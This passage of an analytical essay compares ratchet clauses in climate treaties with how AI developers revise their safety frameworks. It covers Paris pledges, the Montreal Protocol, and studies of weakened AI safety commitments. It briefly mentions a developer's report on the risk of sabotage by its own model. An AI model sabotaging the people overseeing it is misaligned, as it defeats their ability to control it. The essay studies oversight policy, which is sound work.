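Supporters of equal treatment can accept any of these answers in a particular case, but they think the answers vary too much between changes for a fixed rule to capture, and that the parties can weigh them when each proposal comes up. The hospital trust might agree that reliance and switching costs vary, and that the parties can estimate them each time. Pressure is harder to handle that way, because the people under pressure would have to judge how far it has distorted their own decision. If the operator's influence is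 strong and constant, the trust has good reason to want the higher bar in place before the next proposal arrives.

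## Ratchet clauses in climate agreements

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Governments also choose what their pledges measure, so they can weaken a pledge in several ways without openly breaking this one-way rule.

### How the Paris ratchet works

The agreement calls a pledge a *nationally determined contribution*, or NDC. Each party must submit a new one every five years and take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. A government may pledge to cut its total emissions or its emissions relative to the size of its economy. Every five years the parties also review their collective progress in a *global stocktake* and use the results to prepare their next pledges. In the first stocktake, in 2023, they found that they were not on track to meet the agreement's goals.

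Under Article 4.3, each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond the Party's then current nationally determined contribution" and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". That level of ambition depends on national circumstances and on the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*, under which every country must act but rich countries and large historical emitters should do more.

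Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement allows a party to adjust its existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". The agreement has no matching clause for lowering a pledge.

*The structure of the climate debate* (2016) describes how governments turned to this system of pledges after 20 years of failing to negotiate binding emission targets. The system's compliance mechanism is explicitly non-punitive, so countries face no penalty for a weak pledge or a missed target, and they can leave without sanction. The ratchet relies instead on publicity, since other governments, campaigners and voters can compare a new pledge with the old one and object if it is weaker.

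### Whether progression is a legal duty

The climate policy organisation C2ES (2024) notes that under the agreement, parties "shall" communicate a pledge every five years, but that the pledge "will" represent a progression. "Shall" creates an obligation in a treaty, and the legal dispute began when lawyers disagreed about whether "will" does too.

Mayer (2024), in *The 'Highest Possible Ambition' on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, argued that Article 4.3 sets a strong expectation but creates no obligation of its own. Courts could still use it to interpret duties that states have under other laws, especially the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make its best efforts. Another climate lawyer, Alexander Zahar, had argued that whatever ambition a state chooses is its highest possible ambition. Mayer thought this reading would leave the phrase with no effect.

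In 2017, US officials debated whether Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement allowed the United States to lower its target and stay in the agreement. Some thought the clause allowed only upward changes. Susan Biniaz, formerly the State Department's lead climate lawyer, replied that it encourages upward changes but does not prohibit downward ones.

In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that "will" in Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement is prescriptive, so a party's pledges must become more demanding over time. States have some discretion over the content, but they must do their utmost to make each pledge reflect their highest possible ambition. Together, the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Court pointed out that the agreement's requirement for states to explain and account for their pledges would be meaningless if they could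 promise whatever they liked. How much a state must promise depends on its past emissions, level of development and circumstances.

Under the Court's reading, a state that fails to submit a pledge is in breach however hard it tried, while a state that misses its pledged target is in breach only if it did not make its best efforts.

Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, considers the limit on states' discretion to be the Court's most vital contribution on pledges. Le Moli, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement*, goes further and concludes that the Court effectively equated "will" with "shall". Minnerop, in *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake*, places pledges between treaty terms and free choices, as unilateral acts that a treaty prescribes. Advisory opinions do not bind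 states, however, and the older view has survived. *States' Obligations in Relation to NDCs* (2026), a Russian legal study by the International and Comparative Law Research Center, still discusses progression and highest possible ambition under the heading of expectations.

Even if progression is a duty, a breach may be hard to prove. The Court acknowledged that Article 4.3 does not prescribe exactly what counts as a progression, and it did not supply a measure. Mayer (2023), in *Progression requirements applicable to state action on climate change mitigation*, reviewed the first round of updated pledges and found that breaches would be extremely difficult to demonstrate, partly because governments had changed the type of target, its legal status or the data behind it. Lawyers could also judge progression by either a state's efforts or the results it promises. For example, if cheaper solar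 panels will cut emissions by 10% without any new policy, a government that promises a 10% cut has made progress on results but not on effort.

*An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, by Mitchell and Munro, studies clauses in trade, investment and environmental treaties that forbid states from weakening their environmental protection. It finds that these clauses may also leave open how to identify and measure a regression.

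The Court did not address Article 4.11 when it discussed what pledges must contain, so the 2017 argument remains unsettled. A government that lowered its pledge today would still have to explain how the lower figure could be its highest possible ambition.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting the production and consumption of listed chemicals. Under Article 2(9), the parties can change those limits together:

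1. The parties consider the latest scientific and technical assessments.
2. Every party receives the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notification.

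No national parliament has to ratify the change, because each country accepted the procedure when it joined. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, only a country's own government can raise its pledge.

The parties to the protocol soon used the procedure to tighten their limits. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They reached both decisions by consensus, so the option of a majority vote could have influenced them only as a threat.

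The parties can also use Article 2(9) to loosen limits. In 2018 they used it to allow a small remaining allowance of HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products, to go to extra uses such as fire-fighting equipment. The Montreal Protocol therefore sets no higher bar for loosening limits than for tightening them. Its limits became stricter because the parties had made tightening easy and the assessments kept supporting it.

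The protocol also measures its limits in a way that no party can change alone. Each limit is a quantity in tonnes, weighted by how much the chemical damages ozone and usually set as a percentage of consumption in a fixed base year, so a lower limit is clearly a tightening. The parties can also revise the weights, but only through the same collective procedure.

The Montreal Protocol's limits apply only to the chemicals it lists. Manufacturers replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. Adjusting the limits on CFCs could not restrict HFCs, so the parties had to add HFCs to the list through the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

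### India's emissions-intensity target

India promises to cut its *emissions intensity*, the amount of greenhouse gas it emits per unit of GDP. In 2022 it pledged to cut this by 45% from the 2005 level by 2030, and its new pledge, which the UN published in April 2026, raises the cut to 47% by 2035. India also raised its two other numerical targets, so the new pledge appears to satisfy Article 4.3.

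A 45% cut leaves India's intensity at 0.55 of its 2005 level, and a 47% cut at 0.53. Intensity had already fallen to 0.64 by 2020. It has to fall by about 1.5% a year to reach 0.55 by 2030, but by only 0.7% a year to go from there to 0.53 by 2035.

Total emissions are intensity multiplied by GDP. If GDP grows at a yearly rate g and intensity falls at a yearly rate d, emissions grow at

(1 + g)(1 − d) − 1

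With GDP growth of 6%, the old pledge allows emissions to grow by 4.4% a year between 2020 and 2030, while the new one allows 5.2% a year between 2030 and 2035.

A University of Maryland paper, *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, reports the same pattern for every rate of GDP growth from 5% to 8%. The required pace of decline halves, and the permitted growth rate of emissions rises by about 0.8 percentage points. The calculation uses the same GDP growth rate for both periods, so the result does not depend on India's economy speeding up. The paper concludes that Article 4.3 lets a country raise its targets while the limit on its total emissions loosens, because each party chooses its own metric, baseline and accounting rules.

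India's earlier pledge set no limit for 2035, so whether its new pledge is weaker depends on how one extends the earlier one. If India keeps its 2030 target, any target for 2035, however lax, adds a restriction and is formally a tightening. Critics are comparing the new target with what they think the earlier one implied for later years.

| Assumption about the old pledge after 2030 | Intensity it would allow in 2035 (2005 = 1) | India's new limit of 0.53 is |
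|---|---|---|
| Intensity stays at its 2030 limit | 0.55 | Tighter |
| Intensity keeps falling at 1.5% a year | 0.51 | Looser |
| Total emissions stay at their 2030 limit, with GDP growth of 6% | 0.41 | Looser |

India could have kept to the earlier pace by promising a cut of 49%.

Climate Action Tracker (2026), a group that assesses governments' pledges, estimates that the old pledge allows emissions of 4.8 billion tonnes in 2030 and that the new one allows 6.3 billion in 2035, about 64% more than India emitted in 2023. These figures exclude land use and forests, and imply GDP growth of between 6% and 7% a year.

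India will probably emit much less than its pledge allows. According to Climate Action Tracker, existing policies will cut intensity by 47% to 49% by 2030, so India may meet the 2035 target five years early. The same policies would cut it by 54% to 60% by 2035. The permitted growth in emissions is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows that a future government could abandon some of today's policies and still meet the target.

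The other two targets have similar weaknesses. India raised its target for the non-fossil share of generating capacity from 50% in 2030 to 60% in 2035. Chandrasekhar (2026) reports in *Q&A*, published by the news site Carbon Brief, that this share had already reached 52.6% in February 2026, but coal still produced 69% of India's electricity in January. A solar farm counts toward capacity even when the sun isn't shining, so the non-fossil share of capacity can rise much faster than the non-fossil share of electricity produced.

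India raised its third target, for CO₂ absorbed by trees since 2005, from at least 2.5 billion tonnes to at least 3.5 billion. India's forest agency already expected 3.57 billion by 2030 with no extra policies. The agency counts orchards and palm plantations as forest cover, so a company can clear old forest and plant one of these elsewhere without reducing the official total.

India's pledge is also contingent on due international support, Chandrasekhar notes, and India may modify it to match the support it receives. Like an assume-guarantee contract, the pledge commits India to little if the assumed support does not arrive.

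### The case for India's pledge

In *Rethinking India's climate plan through equity, delivery and intent* (Mongabay India, 2026), Ravi Shankar Prasad, formerly India's chief climate negotiator, and Mohana Bharathi Manimaran answer the critics by objecting to judging every country by one standard. The United States has emitted nearly 6.5 times as much CO₂ as India since 1750. India has about 17% of the world's people and around 4% of cumulative emissions. In 2023 it emitted 2.9 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person, compared with a world average of 6.7 and 17.2 in the United States. Prasad and Manimaran think an intensity target suits a country that still has to develop, because it permits growth while making it cleaner.

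The Paris Agreement asks developed countries for absolute emissions cuts, but only encourages developing countries to move towards them over time. According to Le Moli, three judges of the International Court of Justice, Sebutinde, Yusuf and Xue, thought the Court had given differentiated responsibilities too little legal force. Estimates of India's fair share vary widely. Climate Action Tracker finds India's 2035 target far too weak for 1.5°C. *The new NDCs for 2035* (Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Dutch environmental assessment agency, finds the target compatible with 1.5°C if every person has an equal claim on emissions over time, including past emissions, but incompatible if countries share the effort according to income.

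Prasad and Manimaran also point out that India met its 50% capacity target in 2025, five years early, with little foreign finance. Some richer countries are doing worse against their own pledges. Prasad and Manimaran's organisation, CEEW (2026), projects that three negotiating groups, including the European Union, will together emit 9% more than their targets allow in 2030 and 19% more in 2035.

Their equity argument is a good answer to the charge that India is doing less than it should, but it does not show that the ratchet is working. If anything, India's habit of meeting targets years early suggests that they constrain it very little. Navroz Dubash, a climate policy scholar at Princeton whom Chandrasekhar interviewed, says India and China tend to under-commit and then over-comply. He thinks domestic policy and investment are now better guides to progress than pledges. A government that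 knows each pledge will become the minimum for the next also has a reason to promise cautiously.

### Reference levels, boundaries and baselines

China has pledged to cut its emissions to between 7% and 10% below their peak by 2035, as Down To Earth's *Measured targets* reports. China has not specified the peak, which is not yet known. A 10% cut would leave 90 units if emissions peak at 100, but 99 if they peak at 110, so a higher peak allows China to emit more afterwards. The Maryland paper treats this choice of reference level as another form of the freedom that India used.

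For the European Union, the paper identifies the *accounting boundary*, which determines what counts towards a target. A government can move this boundary to include carbon that forests absorb, or emissions cuts it has paid for abroad. The EU moved its boundary in an earlier round too, in 2020, when it raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut to a 55% cut and began to subtract carbon absorbed by forests and soils. Most of the increase was real, but part of it came from the new way of counting.

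Brazil weakened its pledge in 2020 without changing the percentage. Its first pledge had set out a 43% cut in emissions by 2030 from the 2005 level, which Brazil then estimated at about 2.1 billion tonnes. By December 2020, a revised inventory had raised that estimate to about 2.8 billion. The government kept the 43% figure, so the emissions allowed in 2030 rose from 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

The new inventory may well have been more accurate, and a better world model can likewise loosen a battery rule for sound reasons. But Brazil could have kept its original limit by raising the percentage to 57%. Young activists sued the government over the change in 2021. Brazil raised the percentage in 2022 and, after a change of government, returned to its original limit of 1.2 billion tonnes in 2023. Publicity helped restore the limit, but this took three years and depended on outsiders converting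 the percentages into tonnes.

Countries that promise cuts against a projection of future emissions have still more room to loosen their pledges. The OECD's *Accounting for baseline targets in NDCs* examines what happens when these countries update the projection during the pledge period because their assumptions have changed or their methods have improved. A higher projection allows higher emissions for the same percentage cut.

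### Leaving the agreement

A country can avoid arguing about progression by withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. The United States has withdrawn twice. Its second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, a year after it gave notice, and ended its pledge to cut emissions by 61% to 66% from 2005 levels by 2035. Canada left the agreement's predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, in 2012, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

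States that withdraw still have duties under customary law. The International Court of Justice held that this law obliges all states to prevent significant harm to the climate, and Foster notes that it will continue to bind the United States. But customary law contains no numerical pledge to use as a baseline. If the United States rejoined, as it did in 2021, it could argue that it had no "then current" pledge to improve on.

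A strict ratchet can make leaving an agreement more attractive. In the 2017 debate, officials who wanted to leave the Paris Agreement cited the strict reading of Article 4.11, arguing that a country that may not lower its target can escape it only by withdrawing. The Montreal Protocol discourages withdrawal by restricting trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it, but the Paris Agreement has no comparable measure.

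### Pledges for 2035

By late March 2026 more than 130 countries had submitted new pledges, most of them for 2035. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) compares this round with earlier ones by calculating how fast the world's energy-related CO₂ emissions would change if every country did exactly what it had pledged.

| Round of pledges | Yearly change in emissions |
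|---|---|
| First pledges for 2030, submitted in 2016 | +0.6% |
| Revised pledges for 2030, submitted around the 2021 Glasgow conference | about −1% |
| New pledges, 2024 to 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% if countries also meet their conditional pledges |

Pledges became much stronger between the first and second rounds, as the designers of the ratchet had hoped, but weaker in the third. The reversal reflects both weaker promises and the loss of the United States, one of the largest emitters, whose abandoned commitments no longer count in the total. The remaining advanced economies have pledged cuts averaging 5.5% a year.

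Hooijschuur and colleagues count all greenhouse gases and find a modest improvement. They expect the new pledges to bring global emissions in 2035 about 2.5 billion tonnes below the level implied by the pledges for 2030. Emissions fall much faster than this in pathways that limit warming, so the gap between pledges and a 1.5°C pathway grows by 6 billion tonnes between 2030 and 2035, to 28 or 29 billion.

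Much of the improvement comes from policies that go beyond the pledges. For China, India and Russia, Hooijschuur and colleagues used the emissions expected under current policies, which are lower than the levels those countries pledged. If every country instead emitted as much as its pledge allows, total emissions in 2035 would be 6.0 to 6.8 billion tonnes higher, which is more than current policies worldwide are expected to produce.

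Few governments have used the option to tighten their targets early. Only about 15 parties, which together produce about 1% of global emissions, strengthened or otherwise updated their 2030 targets when they submitted their 2035 pledges.

None of this shows what governments would have pledged without a ratchet. The stronger 2021 pledges may have owed more to cheap solar power and a change of US president than to Article 4.3, and the weaker 2025 pledges might have been weaker still without that article. The ratchet has probably most affected the figures that are easy to compare. India raised all its headline targets and Brazil kept its percentage the same, but both countries' new pledges allowed more emissions than their earlier ones.

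### A ratchet on the battery floor

A ratchet in a formal specification, like one in a climate agreement, constrains only the quantity it measures. Suppose the operator, the hospital trust and the consumer body agree that the floor in R1, a percentage of battery capacity, may only go up. New batteries hold 100 MWh, so a floor of 20% keeps 20 MWh in reserve. Some years later the batteries hold only 80 MWh, and the operator corrects the capacity figure in the world model. It then proposes to raise the floor to 22%. This counts as a tightening when both floors are compared at the corrected capacity, but the reserve would be 17.6 MWh, less than the original 20 MWh. A ratchet on megawatt-hours would have protected the trust better by keeping the required reserve at 20 MWh or more.

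R2 is safer because it limits frequency excursions per 10,000 hours. If it instead allowed one excursion per 100 GWh of electricity delivered, the parties could tighten the limit to one per 110 GWh, and a 30% rise in deliveries would still increase the permitted number of excursions by 18%. India's intensity target works the same way. A solver that compared only the two ratios would not detect the problem.

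The battery rules have one advantage over climate pledges because they have no target year. The 20% floor stays in force until the parties change it, so there is always an old rule to compare with the new one. If the parties gave a rule an expiry date, they would need to agree what limit applies afterwards. Otherwise its replacement would be compared with no rule at all, and even a very weak one would count as progress.

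The Montreal Protocol suggests a way to handle changes of measure. The three parties could put the definition of capacity, the unit of account and the list of hospitals under joint control, and require the same consent to change any of them as to loosen a rule. They would also have to define which equipment the specification covers. Otherwise, an operator that could not lower the floor might connect its new batteries to a second controller that the three rules do not govern.

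## How AI developers have revised their safety frameworks

AI developers publish *safety frameworks*, policies on how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they will apply. Most frameworks set thresholds. For example, a company might promise stricter security for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

These frameworks are prose policies, not formal specifications. They have no world model or verifier. A solver cannot compare two versions because phrases such as "substantially accelerating" have no exact meaning. Each company writes the framework that binds it, and can usually change it without anyone else's agreement. But the frameworks are the best available record of how AI safety commitments change. Twelve developers have published one, and seven of them have published at least two versions.

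### Counting the changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions of safety frameworks. A commitment is any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, whether it "must", "intends to" or "may" do it. Zhu labelled each one as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document or non-binding section, or added. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what a test result obliges the company to do.

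Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, and the rest strengthened it. Zhu counted 173 new commitments separately.

Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. xAI published no account of its four revisions. In the other eight revisions, companies did not clearly identify 64% of material changes. For 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general class without explaining how it had changed, and for 30% they mentioned neither. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were harder to spot in seven of the eight revisions.

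| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Share not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
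| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Every revision in the table weakened some commitments and strengthened others. Some individual commitments were also weakened in some ways and strengthened in others. Zhu counted these as weakened, much as Progent treats a mixed update as an expansion. Excluding these commitments lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

Vaguer wording is a common kind of weakening in the study. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI "substantially accelerating" research from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling given as an example. In version 3.0, the company replaced the dates with "historical rates" and dropped the example, while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. Because the new wording gives no number or period, outsiders will find it harder to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

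### How far to trust the counts

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu checked 244 of them individually. Zhu then ran the model three more times and re-examined the 249 commitments for which any new code differed from the existing one. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

Those two models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. The overall rates were still similar, with the two models classing 52% and 55% of changes in the sample as not clearly identified, against Zhu's 58%. But Zhu was the only human coder, and all the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

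The 75% figure also depends on excluding additions. If they are included, weakenings make up 230 of 479 material changes, or 48%. A new commitment normally restricts a company, but in some additions the company promises only that it "may" do something, so neither percentage shows whether frameworks have become looser overall.

The counts don't measure importance either. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause counts the same as Google DeepMind's removal of a list of what its post-release monitoring draws on. The total also depends on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu grouped changes by section, the share not clearly identified fell from 64% to 49%. Quacky's counts of cloud-access requests had the same weakness.

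### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

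The commitment to pause had an exception under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. This change loosened the policy, although the commitment to pause remained.

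Version 2.0 also extended the interval between Anthropic's evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late and judged that the extra days had improved the tests. It extended the interval to avoid rushed work, which is a reasonable motive, but a three-day overrun is weak evidence that it needed three more months.

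### A security rule changed days before it applied

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing its models. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The amended version, 2.2, excluded all "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

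Anthropic called the revision minor and published a *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the change might be large. In May 2025, he pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a running thread of short posts, that the new exclusion covered any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had such access. Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard, though it might have complied through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up.

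Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that developers may understand a risk better as it gets closer, and could then reasonably conclude that a lower bar is enough. On this view, voluntary policies are useful mainly because they reveal how a company is thinking. Greenblatt answered on 26 May that much of their purpose is to let people comment in advance and press for improvements, which they can't do if a company changes the policy at the last minute. Greenblatt therefore argued for a norm against substantially weakening a policy "right as it is being applied", accepting that a reasonable company might sometimes do so but saying it should be seen as somewhat bad by default, especially without a good explanation.

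This norm sets a higher bar for loosening at one particular time. The timing makes sense because a company has the most to gain from loosening a safeguard when it is about to delay a product. Cotton-Barratt's point about late knowledge is also sound. Cotton-Barratt then suggested a public comment period before any change takes effect, which would let a company act on what it has learned while giving outsiders time to object.

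### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund identify these main changes:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic cannot reduce to an acceptable level | Pause | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required of Anthropic at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No such case required, and a single higher threshold, at a doubling of AI progress |
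| ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons | Required, with the exception for competitors | Required whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as binding. When it completes or meaningfully modifies a goal, it moves the original wording to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), so readers can compare the old and current versions.

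Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged its own highest standard for protecting models to be "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued in the policy that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead.

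The old policy was realizable in the formal sense, because Anthropic could always have satisfied it by pausing. Anthropic objected that a pause would harm the company and, in its view, safety.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but later came to view it more positively. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding reports like Anthropic's. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

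The old promise still had value despite their doubts about it. As they acknowledge, it made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. It also meant that Anthropic started from strong safeguards and had to justify lowering them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead, so the old default protects more if nobody acts.

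Anthropic also lost some trust over the rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticised the company for going back on earlier commitments. Anthropic had openly explained why it loosened its unilateral commitments, but it did not publish a redline. Zhu found that Anthropic had not clearly identified 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, it never mentioned that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

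### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argues that a binding commitment helps only if its authors predicted the future well. If they didn't, the commitment can force a company to spend effort on measures that do little for safety, or stop it from doing something better.

Karnofsky's evidence comes from Anthropic's experience. The policy pushed the company to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which proved ambitious but achievable. The results for security were more mixed. Staff concentrated on preventing theft of the models, and Karnofsky worries that this took effort away from many small improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. The requirements for more advanced models looked so far out of reach that they gave staff little to work towards.

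The commitment to pause could also distort the company's assessment of its models. People had a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because finding that it had would halt development. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but reports feeling this pressure. Removing the commitment makes it easier to report a high risk honestly, but also to continue development after reporting one.

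Karnofsky wants some friction in revising a policy, and says version 3.0 took about a year. But he thinks people should judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. Greenblatt would put the burden on the company whenever it weakens a policy that is about to apply. The two views are compatible when a company makes a change well in advance, and Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

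Version 3.0, however, removed one threshold and the requirement attached to it just as the requirement was becoming likely to apply. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Anthropic had voluntarily done some of the required work by the time it removed the threshold, since it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Even so, Greenblatt's norm would call for a specific justification for the removal, and Karnofsky's general case for flexibility does not provide one.

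### Safeguards that depend on competitors

According to Zhu, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities (the framework's terms for its danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI listed this clause in its changelog. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework similarly allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

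These clauses turn a promise into something like an assume-guarantee contract, in which the company guarantees its safeguards on the assumption that its rivals have similar ones. They address a real problem, since one company's safeguards may prevent little harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, and can drive customers to a less careful supplier. But if several companies have such clauses, a single release could loosen all their policies, and each company that then lowered its safeguards would give the others a further reason to do the same.

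A company can use a clause like this without revising its policy. Suppose the battery specification let the floor fall to 10% whenever a neighbouring grid ran its batteries below 20%. The neighbour's decision would then lower the floor without giving the hospital trust a vote. The loosening happens when the parties adopt the clause, so any stricter procedure has to apply then.

### The delays of November 2026

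Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). It also introduced a 14-day wait before any new model may help build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop,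 2026).

These decisions support Anthropic's claim that a company can act cautiously without a binding commitment. Version 3.1 of its policy had stated in April that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic also made the decisions while facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

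A voluntary delay does not change what a company's policy allows, so Anthropic can end its delay without revising its policy or explaining a change. Similarly, if a battery controller keeps 30% in reserve under a rule that requires only 20%, the operator could return to 20% the next day without asking anyone. When Anthropic made an earlier, temporary change of pace, Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that it was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

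Amodei (2026) partly agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but calls for legislation on its pace and hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time.

### Revision duties in California and the EU

Two sets of rules now require developers to explain changes to their frameworks. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must reassess their frameworks at least once a year. Each time they update a framework, they must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

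According to Zhu, both duties are the same whether a company weakens or strengthens a commitment. The US Supreme Court's test for agencies is also the same in either direction. SB 53 allows 30 days for the justification, so a company can weaken a safeguard first and defend the change afterwards, which would not satisfy Greenblatt.

Zhu's main criticism is that a company can explain why it changed a framework without revealing everything it changed. A line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" gives readers a reason to look further, but they have to find the affected commitments themselves. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% of the changes in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign of improvement.

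Zhu proposes an *enumeration duty*. Developers would have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it tightens or loosens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The duty would apply equally to tightening and loosening, but it would probably expose more loosenings, because companies now leave more of them unidentified. Regulators could also use the list to identify loosenings, which they must do before they can apply a higher bar to them.

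Zhu thinks that a redline would satisfy the duty. It would help readers find changes. When Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two of them unclear. But a redline alone does not label changes as weaker or stronger, which Zhu wants companies to do.

A company is also most likely to err in its own favour when judging whether a change tightens or loosens its framework. A solver can classify a change to a Cedar policy, but someone has to judge a change to prose. Anthropic and Greenblatt, for example, disagreed about how much protection a footnote had removed. A company's list of changes would therefore need an outside check. The EU's AI Office could compare the versions, since it already receives every update from the companies that have signed the code.

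## Veto rights over relaxation

A developer that writes its own safety framework can weaken it without anyone else's consent. The parties to a shared specification can prevent this by creating a *veto over relaxation*, which lets its holder block changes that loosen the specification but not changes that add restrictions.

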